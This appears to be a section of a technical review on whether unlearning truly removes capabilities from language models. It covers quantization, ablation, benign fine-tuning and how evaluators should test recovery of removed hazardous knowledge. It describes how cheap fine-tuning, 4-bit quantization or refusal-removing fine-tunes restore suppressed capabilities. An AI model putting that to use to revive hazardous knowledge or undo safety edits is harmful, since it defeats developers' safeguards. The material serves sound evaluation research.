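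### Skills that collapse within a few steps

Multiple-choice questions can't establish whether a model can still write a working program. Proud and Fram tested this by having Qwen3-8B write Perl programs for 33 problems, with four attempts at each, and running the results. The original model solved 93.9%. They then applied RMU to all 36 layers and saved the model at close intervals. The solve rate fell slowly to 45.5% at step 367, then dropped to 11.4% six steps later.

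Six small updates are unlikely to have erased a programming language. They more likely broke something the model needs to write programs, and Proud and Fram warn that losing the ability to produce working code does not prove deletion. In their pilot runs, edits to many layers soon led to truncated or empty programs. An edit to layer 6 alone caused a gradual decline, and the failed programs were still recognisably Perl. Proud and Fram sampled only one run densely enough to locate the collapse so precisely. But RepNoise, which pushes activations for the target material towards random noise, caused a sharp drop within a single step in all eight runs.

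Token probabilities were a poor guide to these losses, so evaluators need to run a model's programs to find out whether it can still write working ones. Proud and Fram measured how much each edit lowered the average log probability of the tokens in correct Perl solutions. After a drop of 0.249, which makes a typical token about 22% less likely, the RepNoise models had lost 76% to 93% of their working Perl. After about the same drop, the NPO models had lost 8% to 15%.

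In all five runs that edited only layer 6, Proud and Fram could find a saved model that had lost more than half of its Perl ability while its pass rates in Python and Bash had each fallen by less than 10 points. Edits to more layers achieved this in at most two runs out of five. All five single-layer models would have passed an immediate test for selective removal, but training on just 8 examples gave each of them back at least half of what it had lost. Eight examples can hardly teach a programming language, so much of the skill was presumably still in the weights.

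The researchers had also picked those five models in hindsight, which a developer deciding when to stop can't do. When they used a rule fixed in advance to stop edits to all layers, three of five runs damaged Bash before reaching the Perl target. They added Bash to the retain set, but all five new runs still damaged Bash first.

### Rounding can undo an edit

Training usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number (fp32), but developers often release models in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near a weight $w_0$, neighbouring bf16 values are a distance

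$$u = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w_0| \rfloor - 7}$$

apart, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If an edit changes $w_0$ by less than half of $u$, converting the model to bf16 puts the weight back where it was.

Proud and Fram illustrate this with a weight of about 0.0123. The nearest bf16 value is 0.012329, and $u$ is $2^{-14}$, or about 0.000061. Adding 0.00001 gives 0.012339 during training, but conversion to bf16 rounds it back to 0.012329, so the change is lost. Adding 0.0001 gives 0.012429, which rounds to 0.012451, so the change survives. In general, changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight disappear.

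Gentle edits consist largely of such changes. Proud and Fram compared the fp32 and bf16 versions of Perl edits made by gradient ascent with a retain term and by SimNPO, a relative of NPO. The edits lowered the log probability of correct solutions 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in fp32 as in the saved bf16 copies. Each method was run only once. The two tests also differed in the precision of the calculations, so rounding of the weights may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who tests in fp32 and publishes the weights in bf16 may be reporting results for a version of the model that nobody else will run.

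Rounding can also hide recovery. When Proud and Fram retrained a model without Perl on 8 examples at a very low learning rate (the setting for the size of each update), 82% of the regained skill was lost in the 16-bit test. At ten times that learning rate or more, nearly all of the measured recovery remained, so conversion to bf16 doesn't protect against an attacker who uses a higher learning rate. Counting rounded weights can't replace testing, either. In some small fine-tunes that removed refusals, conversion erased 37% to 41% of the intended weight changes, but the number of harmful requests the models obeyed changed by at most 8 out of 200.

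Quantization to 8 or 4 bits rounds much more coarsely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a different group from the one behind NPO, used a scheme in which the step between neighbouring values is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

for a group of weights stored with $N$ bits. If the largest weight in the group were 200, the step would be about 1.6 with 8 bits and 25 with 4 bits. Unlearning methods tend to keep the edited weights close to the originals, because they use low learning rates and a retain term to protect general ability. At 4 bits, the original and edited models may therefore round to nearly the same network.

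Zhang and colleagues tested this on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Methods with a retain term left the model with 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and 4-bit quantization raised this to 83%. Quantization to 8 bits changed little, as the smaller step would predict. The news results for gradient ascent with one kind of retain term show what happens in detail:

| Model | Forget questions, full precision | Forget questions, 4-bit | Retain questions, full precision | Retain questions, 4-bit |
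|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Edited | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

The scores measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. At 4 bits, the edited model scores only 3.5 points below the 4-bit original on the forget questions, so most of the edit's effect has gone. It also regains most of its losses on the retain questions, as expected if rounding undoes the whole edit, including the damage. The retrained model gains little on the forget questions, so quantization probably doesn't raise such scores by itself. Comparing the edited model with the full-precision original instead would make it seem to have recovered only 65% of its loss.

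Quantization does not always restore knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive unlearning requests on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0 and stayed there after 4-bit quantization. Paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak and five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised it to 0.03% at most. Further training on the forget set brought it back to 78.21%.

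These findings are compatible if quantization reverses only small edits. A hundred rounds of gradient ascent probably moved the weights too far for rounding to put them back. Testing after quantization takes very little compute, and a rise is strong evidence against removal, but the absence of a rise is only weak evidence about what further training would do.

### Ablation and compensation

If an ablation sets the output of one part of a model to zero, later layers can fail simply because they never received such an input in training. The ablated part then looks more important to the capability than it is. Similarly, suddenly silencing one brain area can make healthy areas elsewhere fail.

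A gentler alternative is to replace the part's output with what it produced for another prompt. Later layers then get a normal kind of signal with the wrong content. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that was completing factual statements about, for example, which sport a named athlete plays. They ablated each layer in turn for 1,209 prompts, using outputs from 15 other prompts.

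In such a model, each layer adds its output to a running total, from which the network finally computes a raw score (a logit) for every possible next token. This lets a researcher work out how much one layer adds directly to the score of the model's preferred answer, and compare that with how far the score drops when the layer is gone:

$$\text{drop in score} = \text{direct contribution lost} - \text{compensation by later layers}$$

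McGrath and colleagues expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation might also break later parts. For most layers it was smaller. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that added 1.0 to the score would lower the score by only about 0.3. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the preferred answer's score but reduced it less after the ablation.

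All of this happened within a single pass through the network, with no change to the weights. The model had not practised coping with missing parts either, since it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout was the cause of this ability.

Compensation can mislead a developer who removes parts one at a time to decide which to ablate. Removing an important part may lower the score only slightly, and a backup may contribute nothing until the main route is gone. For an evaluator, a lower score can hide a second, weaker route to the same answer. McGrath and colleagues studied simple recall in one model, so their 70% figure may not apply to complex skills. Compensation and disruption can also occur together, so a single drop in score is a poor measure of what a part does.

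Ablating randomly chosen parts of a model gives a useful comparison. Proud and Fram used PISCES, a method that edits internal features linked to a concept, to remove facts about Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland from a small model. The edited models resisted retraining better than matched RMU models. But when the researchers applied the same operation to random features, several of the resulting models also resisted retraining, even though those edits had removed less to begin with. The resistance may therefore have come from the operation itself rather than from finding the right features.

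Other methods that tried to locate the knowledge before deleting it did no better. Deleting selected pieces of a model's weights lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell. Another method, which searched a 67-million-parameter model for components to delete, failed even on the facts used to fit the method.

In another model of that size, Proud and Fram reset the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the network's input) of 140 names. Recall of 27 facts fell to 6%, and embeddings copied from a similar model raised it to 82%. The same kind of transplant also raised recall from 3% to 60% in a reference model trained on text without those names, so the copied embeddings themselves contained a good deal of knowledge. The recovery to 82% therefore doesn't prove that the facts had survived deeper in the network.

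### When general damage looks like removal

A model that can no longer answer anything will pass every test of removal. In Zhang and colleagues' quantization experiments, only plain gradient ascent kept forget scores at zero at 4 bits, and its retain scores were also zero. Jang and colleagues found that four of the methods that withstood their prompts had also lowered scores on a short version of MMLU. Some of the apparent robustness of those four methods may come from having weakened the model.

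Attempts to make edits more durable can further damage the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. One model edited this way kept its low forget scores after quantization but scored 0.2% on a truthfulness test, compared with 33.6% for the original model.

A general collapse in accuracy also does not mean that the knowledge is permanently gone. Xu and colleagues ran 100 rounds of gradient ascent at different learning rates. At a moderate rate, accuracy fell to 9.1% on the forget set and 6.2% on the retain set. At six times that rate, both fell to zero. Both models would have looked ruined in an immediate test. After training on the forget set, however, the model edited at the moderate rate recovered to 80.0% on the forget set and 65.0% on the retain set, about the same as before the edit, while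 the model edited at the higher rate stayed near 2% on both.

The activations did differ before retraining. Xu and colleagues measured how far each layer's average activations had moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most. The average distance was about 12 in the model that recovered and 133 in the one that did not. They were looking for lasting loss of the target knowledge without damage elsewhere, but did not find it in their main experiments. They saw something like it only when they kept the forget set out of the retraining data.

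To detect such damage, the evaluator should plot how far each edit lowers the forget score against how far it lowers the retain score, as Chew and colleagues did for every setting they tried. In many settings, the model lost about as much retained knowledge as target knowledge. Gradient difference ranked among their best methods, yet it cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictures it was supposed to keep recognising from 86.69% to 56.70%. How methods rank also depends on tuning. RMU clearly beat a rival method at one learning rate but lost to it at five times that rate.

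### TRIAGE

Broad tests such as MMLU can miss damage to subjects close to the target. Ataee and Triantafillou designed TRIAGE to look for it inside the model, using three collections of text: the forget set, an adjacent set from the same field that the model should retain, and a generic set from Wikipedia. For each weight $\theta_i$ that the edit could change, they compute

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left( \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2,$$

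where $L(x)$ is the model's loss on text $x$ from collection $C$. The value is large when a small change in the weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts those texts. The measure, called CoFi, is the size of the change in all these values between the original and edited models, as a percentage of their original size.

TRIAGE then assigns the edit to one of four classes, applying the rules in this order:

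| Class | Rule | Example on Llama-3.1-8B (forget / adjacent / generic) |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | All three shifts are below 1.5% | Obliviate: 0.08% / 0.08% / 0.93% |
| Globally destructive | The generic shift exceeds 1% and is at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two | Gradient ascent: 4.17% / 6.86% / 15.26% |
| Partially localized | The forget shift is larger than the adjacent shift | RMU: 7.05% / 6.04% / 0.24% |
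| Collateral dominant | The adjacent shift is at least as large as the forget shift | NPO: 6.06% / 12.24% / 1.85% |

Ataee and Triantafillou chose 0.75 because none of the ratios they observed fell between 0.66 and 0.85. The class describes one edit to one model, not the method in general. For example, RMU was partially localized on the Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B. Even on Llama-3.1-8B, where it was the only one of 12 methods classed as partially localized, RMU disturbed the adjacent set almost as much as the forget set.

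CoFi detects a change in the model's sensitivity, which could reflect deletion, suppression or a new route to the same answer. Across the 12 methods, its internal measure of selectivity had essentially no correlation with the behavioural one. For example, NPO lowered accuracy on WMDP by 29.4% of its original value and on related MMLU subjects by 16.4%, which looks moderately selective, but its CoFi shift was twice as large on the adjacent set as on the forget set. Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether CoFi picks up damage that the questions don't detect or changes that don't affect behaviour.

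They also retrained 11 of the edited Llama models to see how much accuracy on the forget set came back. Models with a larger CoFi shift on the forget set tended to regain more, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly). A correlation at least this strong would arise by chance 3% of the time.

The correlation is weaker support for prediction than it may seem. Three of the 11 edits removed almost nothing, so there was almost nothing to regain. The correlation therefore partly reflects the difference between these edits and the ones that had an effect. All the models also came from one original, and Ataee and Triantafillou measured the points regained rather than the share of the loss that was recovered.

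The shift on generic text may be more useful to an evaluator. In the retraining test, RMU, which had a small generic shift, regained 27 percentage points, while the three globally destructive edits regained at most 1.2 points. Those three would have looked like the most durable removals to an evaluator who measured neither the generic shift nor general ability.

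## Testing after benign fine-tuning

Models keep changing after their developers have tested them. A developer may add another round of instruction training or make the model unlearn something else on request, and a customer may fine-tune it on their own letters and manuals. Neither is trying to restore a removed capability, and few would notice if they did. A test after benign fine-tuning estimates how easily such ordinary training undoes the removal.

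Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that companies selling fine-tuning as a service can reject data on a forbidden subject, but will struggle to spot harmless-looking data that also restores the removed capability.

### Ten examples of general biology

In the best-known result, from 2024, Łucki and colleagues took the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, made a second version with NPO, and trained a third merely to refuse questions about hazardous biology. They trained the third with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response over another, in this case a refusal over the correct answer.

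They then fine-tuned each model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of added ones. Ten examples from WMDP's biology retain set, used three times each and one at a time, made 30 updates in all. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions changed as follows:

| Method | Original model | After the edit | After 10 examples | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
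| RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| Refusal training | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

The RMU model gained 31.7 points, which means it answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten texts on general biology, none longer than 1,024 tokens, can't have taught it that much about dangerous pathogens, so most of the knowledge must have survived the edit. MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

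The refusal-trained model is a useful comparison because nobody expects refusal training to delete knowledge. Even so, it had the lowest immediate score of the three models and then recovered a smaller share than the RMU model did. On this evidence, RMU hides hazardous biology knowledge no more securely than refusal training does.

Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material, but general biology is close enough to it that the result may not hold for more distant data. Still, a customer in medicine or farming might well supply general biology examples.

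The comparison between methods is also uneven. The RMU model was trained on plain text, while the NPO and refusal models were trained on multiple-choice questions, the same format as the test. The shared format probably helped them on the test, which makes NPO's lower share more notable. But NPO had also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points, compared with 1 point for RMU, and some of its resistance may come from this wider damage.

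Łucki and colleagues report no score for the original model after the same fine-tuning, so part of each gain could be a general improvement at answering such questions. That part is unlikely to be large, because a gain of 20 or 30 points from ten examples would be extraordinary in a model that had already reached 64%.

### Public articles on related subjects

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on public information could bring hazardous knowledge back. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge based on the articles. They made sure no paragraph directly answered a test question. After fine-tuning the model on these paragraphs, they asked it 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10.

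The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67, gradient difference to 1.09 and NPO to 1. Fine-tuning on the paragraphs then raised the three averages to 5.2, 5.2 and 5.08, so each model recovered 83% to 85% of what it had lost.

These shares probably overstate how much knowledge returned. The grader scored answer quality, and the edited models often produced broken text, so a model that only regained fluent English would have scored higher even if some of its biology was wrong.

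The experiment also falls between benign fine-tuning and adaptation. The paragraphs contained no answers, but the researchers chose the articles for their relevance to the test questions, which no ordinary customer would do. An evaluator who runs such a test should report it separately from a test on data customers might plausibly bring.

Hu and colleagues found clearer evidence with copyrighted text. They made Llama-2-7b-chat memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned it, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the model produced text much closer to Rowling's than it had just after unlearning, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. General facts about the characters can't supply the novel's exact wording, so it must have still been in the weights.

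Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but could not restore its ability to complete sentences. The evaluator therefore needs to use several question formats both before and after fine-tuning, since a capability may return in only one of them. Hu and colleagues also had more success when they knew which layer RMU had targeted.

### Subject and sentence form

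It seems natural that training on a related subject should restore more than training on an unrelated one. Hu and colleagues tested this with lists of English first names. They trained Llama-2-7b to memorise lists in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then unlearned the male names until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on different texts and counted how often the pair came back:

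| Fine-tuning text | Prompts that produced the pair |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No fine-tuning | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that related text works better, and the top row supports them. But the differences in the other rows look more like an effect of the text's form than of its subject. The Japanese text did no better than gibberish, even though it contained the key name, while the lists of women's names did about twice as well.

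Yoon and colleagues make that argument in full. They began with BLUR, a benchmark that compares fine-tuning on closely related passages, loosely related passages and "Lorem ipsum" filler. Several researchers from the names experiment had reported that, on this benchmark, recovery increases with the topical relevance of the fine-tuning text. But the three datasets differ in size, and BLUR measures recovery after one pass through each, so the larger datasets gave the model more updates.

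When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of updates and took the best score at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, the filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter did. They measured the overlap between the fine-tuned model's answers and the original model's, which counts shared phrasing as well as shared facts.

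For a sharper test they used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They unlearned ten authors from Llama-2-7b-chat and then asked for each author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and a date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as which awards they had won. Another contained questions with the same wording as the test but about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences were, they used

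$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one insertion, for example, so their similarity is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. The set with the same wording had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, against 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

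With all three unlearning methods tested, training on similarly worded questions about other people restored more names than further training on the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the similarly worded questions brought names back, while training on the same authors restored none. SCRUB, another unlearning method, suppressed the names fastest, but similarly worded questions restored them completely.

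The contrast is even stronger than Yoon and colleagues suggest, because the questions about the same authors contained their names. One question was where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer given was Kuwait City. Strictly speaking, this set was therefore not benign. Yet training on it did not restore the names as well as training on the other set did, and a reference model that had never seen the ten authors did not learn their names from it.

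Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to stock phrases repeated in the forget set, such as "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent reduced the probability of these phrases more than that of the names. Fine-tuning on similar questions restored the phrases, and the model then produced the names again.

TOFU is an extreme case, with a few questions built on one template. The evidence from BLUR is much more limited. On the WMDP part, the three datasets' similarities to the test questions (0.22, 0.21 and 0.18) follow the same order as their relevance, so the effects of subject and form can't be separated. Ignoring subject would be premature, but a test that varies only the subject could easily miss a recovery that similarly worded data would cause.

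### How much data it takes

Xu and colleagues compared types of data at several sizes. They used the Yi-6B model that quantization, paraphrases and a jailbreak had failed to revive, whose accuracy on a forget set of abstracts and program code had fallen from 78.9% to zero. They fine-tuned it on the retain set, on unrelated general text and, for comparison, on the forget set itself, which counts as adaptation. Accuracy on the forget set recovered as follows:

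| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text | Forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 67.28% |
| 30% | 11.24% | 6.48% | 75.77% |
| 60% | 45.24% | 38.83% | 77.13% |
| 100% | 75.86% | 65.66% | 79.20% |

An evaluator who had stopped at 10% of the data would have reported that benign data restored nothing. With the full amount, the recovered share was 96% for the retain set and 83% for unrelated text. The share was higher for the retain set at every size, but the gap was small compared with the effect of using more data.

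Much of the recovery these shares measure may be a return of general ability, because the edit had ruined the model as a whole. A model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would presumably still score well above zero on them, since it could predict ordinary English and code. The Harry Potter experiment has less of this problem, since general ability doesn't produce a novel's exact sentences.

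Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned edited models on a Traditional Chinese corpus, then measured how far the activations on forget-set text still were from those of the original model. The average distance fell from 17.1 to 5.0 for the gentlest edit, but only from 193 to 167 for the harshest. They report distances here rather than accuracy, so the result shows that the models' internal states partly returned to the original, but not whether the models regained the answers.

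### Other kinds of removal

Models can also recover capabilities that were removed by methods other than gradient ascent and similar techniques. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lo and colleagues in which retraining restored knowledge after the researchers had pruned certain neurons. Deleting parts of a network therefore doesn't guarantee that a capability will stay removed if the remaining parts are retrained.

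Image models have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues cite work from 2025 on image classifiers and on diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. In both, classes or concepts that developers had apparently erased came back after further training.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) specifies only what a model should keep, such as medical knowledge, whereas the usual method specifies what to remove. Training pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on text it generated itself, while ordinary fine-tuning preserves its medical skills. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 1% or less, even with jailbreaks. But fine-tuning an edited model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, raised the rate to about 40%.

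They conclude that the edit had suppressed the harmful capabilities without fully erasing them, and recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards. That advice is sensible, but the 40% doesn't measure knowledge alone. Attacks also succeed more often when a model stops refusing, and fine-tuning can cause this even in an unedited model. When Sasaki and colleagues trained the original Llama-3.2-3B on medical data alone, the success rate on one set of jailbreaks rose from 18.1% to 60.3%. An evaluator would have to fine-tune the original model on the same 400 examples to find out how much of the 40% came from undoing the edit.

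### Edits that held

Some edits have survived benign fine-tuning. In one set of experiments, Xu and colleagues used gradient difference together with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights with the most influence on the target material. They then fine-tuned the edited models on half of the retain set or on unrelated text:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Forget-set accuracy: original, edited, fine-tuned | Recovered share, forget set | Recovered share, retain set |
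|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, half the retain set | 78.9%, 37.8%, 46.9% | 22% | 25% |
| Yi-6B, unrelated text | 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% | 7% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, unrelated text | 78.3%, 48.5%, 53.2% | 16% | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B, unrelated text | 76.4%, 42.6%, 49.8% | 21% | 28% |

Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the shares in the third column are low. But the last column, which applies the same formula to retain-set accuracy, gives a reason for doubt. The edits had also lowered retain-set accuracy by 6 to 14 points, and fine-tuning recovered less than half of that loss. In the first row it recovered only a quarter, even though the model was training on retain-set data. The edit may have been durable, or the fine-tuning may have been too weak to change much.

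Yoon and colleagues tried to make unlearning more durable by removing its dependence on stock phrases. They had GPT-4o rewrite the forget questions in many forms before applying gradient ascent. After 50 steps of this unlearning, fine-tuning on similarly worded questions restored no names, although it had done so after unlearning with the original questions. The new method also did less damage to the model, whose average score on the retain set was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions.

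This result is promising for a change that is easy to make. The obvious next test is whether the edit also survives fine-tuning on questions about other authors in the rewritten forms. A defence against one kind of benign data needs testing on other kinds before anyone relies on it.

Recovery also depends on how strongly the model memorized the original information. In the experiment with first names, when "Anthony Mark" was repeated seven times, the pair returned in every test prompt after 17 updates. With three repetitions it returned in 23% of prompts, and with one occurrence it never returned. Facts that a model rarely met may therefore be easier to remove permanently. Hu and colleagues also found that longer unlearning made recovery harder, but evaluators have to weigh this against the damage it does to the rest of the model.

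### Choosing the data

Since nobody can predict what customers will train on, one benign dataset is not enough. The experiments point to several kinds:

| Fine-tuning data | Reason to include it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| General text, such as Wikipedia articles | It resembles routine further training | Stray passages about the target subject |
| General instructions | Many customers use similar data | Whether the original model also stops refusing |
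| A neighbouring subject, such as general biology | Specialist customers will have it | Direct answers to test questions |
| Other subjects in the wording and format of the test | Form alone may restore the capability | Whether the original model gains from practice with the format |
| Meaningless filler | It shows what updates do regardless of content | Damage to general ability |
| The next unlearning request | Developers may process many of them | All capabilities removed earlier |

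Evaluators should take particular care to include fine-tuning data in the format of the test, because developers tend to leave it out. For an edit tested on WMDP, this data could be four-option questions about history or law. The questions should match the style of the test questions but not reuse their answers or subject matter. If the developer rewrote the forget set in several forms before unlearning, the fine-tuning questions should cover those forms too.

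Screening for the target material requires more than a list of keywords. Hu and colleagues checked their paragraphs for direct answers to the test questions, which is a reasonable minimum. Yoon and colleagues' set about the same authors included names, which shows how easily target material can slip into data that researchers regard as benign. If a reference model gains nothing from the same data, that is stronger evidence that the data contain no target material.

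### Choosing the budget and the learning rate

Evaluators should test with amounts of fine-tuning data that span several orders of magnitude. Łucki and colleagues used between 5 and 1,000 examples, and ten were enough to reverse most of the RMU edit. Xu and colleagues' model needed far more, and recovered almost nothing with the smallest dataset they tried. A reasonable series is 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, followed by a run with as much data as the forget set contained. If the score is still rising at the end of the series, it is a lower bound on recovery, and the evaluator should test with more data if the budget allows.

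The number of updates matters as much as the number of examples. Łucki and colleagues made 30 updates with ten examples. At the batch size of 16 that Yoon and colleagues used, 30 updates would take 480 examples, or many passes over a few examples. A report that gives only the number of examples therefore leaves out much of the information about how much fine-tuning was done. BLUR's ranking of datasets partly reflected this omission.

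The learning rate alone can decide the result. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored names faster than fine-tuning all the weights, and suggest that LoRA makes edited models more vulnerable. But their learning rate was fifty times higher for LoRA (0.0001) than for all the weights (0.000002). Although LoRA normally calls for higher rates, this difference means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. Evaluators should run both kinds of fine-tuning, each at three or more learning rates, raising the rate until the model's general ability begins to suffer.

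A low score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the capability is gone unless the fine-tuning was strong enough to undo a shallow edit. To check, the evaluator can train a copy of the original model to refuse questions about the target subject, as Łucki and colleagues did, and give it the same fine-tuning as the edited model. That copy certainly still contains the knowledge. If its score recovers and the edited model's doesn't, the edit withstood fine-tuning that was strong enough to undo refusal training. If neither recovers, the fine-tuning was too weak, and the evaluator needs more fine-tuning or a higher learning rate.

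### Testing at many checkpoints

Recovery can peak partway through fine-tuning and then decline. When Hu and colleagues tried to restore the titles of invented books in TOFU, success dropped after more than 40 updates, whichever stage of unlearning they started from. In Yoon and colleagues' runs on WMDP, recovery rose and fell within nine updates, and after the second update, training on loosely related passages recovered more than training on closely related ones. A single test at the end of training could have missed the peak in either experiment.

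The evaluator should therefore save the model often, especially early on, and test every saved copy. Saving after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates, and at wider intervals after that, would catch most of the peaks in these experiments. Multiple-choice testing takes little compute compared with the training. For slower tests, such as running programs, the evaluator can use the multiple-choice scores to choose which copies to examine, and add a few others in case the capability recovers at different times in different test formats.

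For a safety claim, the highest score counts here too, since a customer may stop training at that point. It needs the same allowance for luck as the highest score across question formats. If a model were guessing on 100 four-option questions, the best of nine independent scores would average about 31%, compared with 25% for a single score. With 1,273 questions, the best would average about 27%. Scores from neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so taking the best of them inflates the result less. The evaluator should take the highest score from the fine-tuned original model in the same way, and retest the edited model's best checkpoint on fresh questions.

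When a dataset has only ten examples, a different ten may give a different result, so evaluators need to repeat the smallest runs with several random samples. They should report the range of scores across samples and the highest confirmed score, along with the budget that produced it.

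## Why unrelated training can restore a removed capability

When training on ten general biology texts restores most of what an edit had suppressed, the training must be uncovering something the edit left in the weights. It is hard to study how this happens in language models, because nobody can list every document that taught a given fact, and retraining a large model without those documents costs too much. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) instead studied image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch.

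The researchers trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Their forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes that a model often misclassifies unless it has trained on them. The experiment would have shown nothing with ordinary aeroplanes, because a reference model that was not trained on those pictures still recognises nearly all of them.

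After unlearning with methods such as SCRUB, models scored around 50% on the forget set of 500 aeroplane pictures, close to the score of a reference model trained without them. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the retain set alone. Several edited models rose to nearly 100%, while the reference model stayed at about 50%. The retain set was related to the forget set, since it included 4,500 other aeroplanes. But training on those aeroplanes didn't improve the reference model's accuracy on the forget set, so the edited models must have kept some trace of the forgotten pictures.

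A simple privacy test run before the fine-tuning found no such trace. The test used a model's loss on a picture to judge whether the picture had been in the training data. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the reference model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Distance and linear connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the edited weights that would predict recovery, and found two. One is the distance between the original weights $\theta_o$ and the edited weights $\theta_e$:

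$$\lVert \theta_e - \theta_o \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{e,i} - \theta_{o,i})^2}$$

Methods that moved the weights only a little, including SCRUB, were the easiest to reverse. The other predictor is linear mode connectivity. To measure it, the researcher mixes the two sets of weights,

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_o + t\,\theta_e,$$

and tests the mixture at steps from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. If accuracy holds up all the way, the models are linearly connected. If it collapses in between, a barrier separates them. The reference model was behind a barrier even though its training had started from the same initial weights as the original model's. SCRUB's edited model was not.

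Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to recovery more reliably than the barrier did. One method was designed to create a barrier and produced the largest one, but it left the weights fairly close to the original and resisted recovery less well than methods that moved them further. The table compares two methods that moved the weights further. One fine-tunes on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The other adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set.

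| Edit | Epochs of fine-tuning in the edit | Forget-set accuracy after the edit | Forget-set accuracy after benign fine-tuning | Accuracy on new pictures after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100% | 99.99% | 93.71% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.75% | 66.14% | 92.80% |
| Random noise | 1 | 43.50% | 61.07% | 90.14% |
| Random noise | 100 | 45.75% | 58.59% | 89.64% |

Siddiqui and colleagues count both 100-epoch edits as resistant. That is fair compared with SCRUB, but if the original model recognised all the forgotten pictures, the recovered shares are still 42% and 24%. The noise method also lowered accuracy on new pictures by about three points more than weight decay did. Across all the methods, those that resisted recovery best had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

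A large distance between the original weights and the new ones does not guarantee that the capability is gone. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves the weights but leaves the model's answers unchanged, so a developer could increase the distance without removing the capability. A method that deliberately pushed the weights away from the original worked well in ResNet-18 but failed in the larger ResNet-34 with the same settings. A small distance is still a useful warning that the capability may remain.

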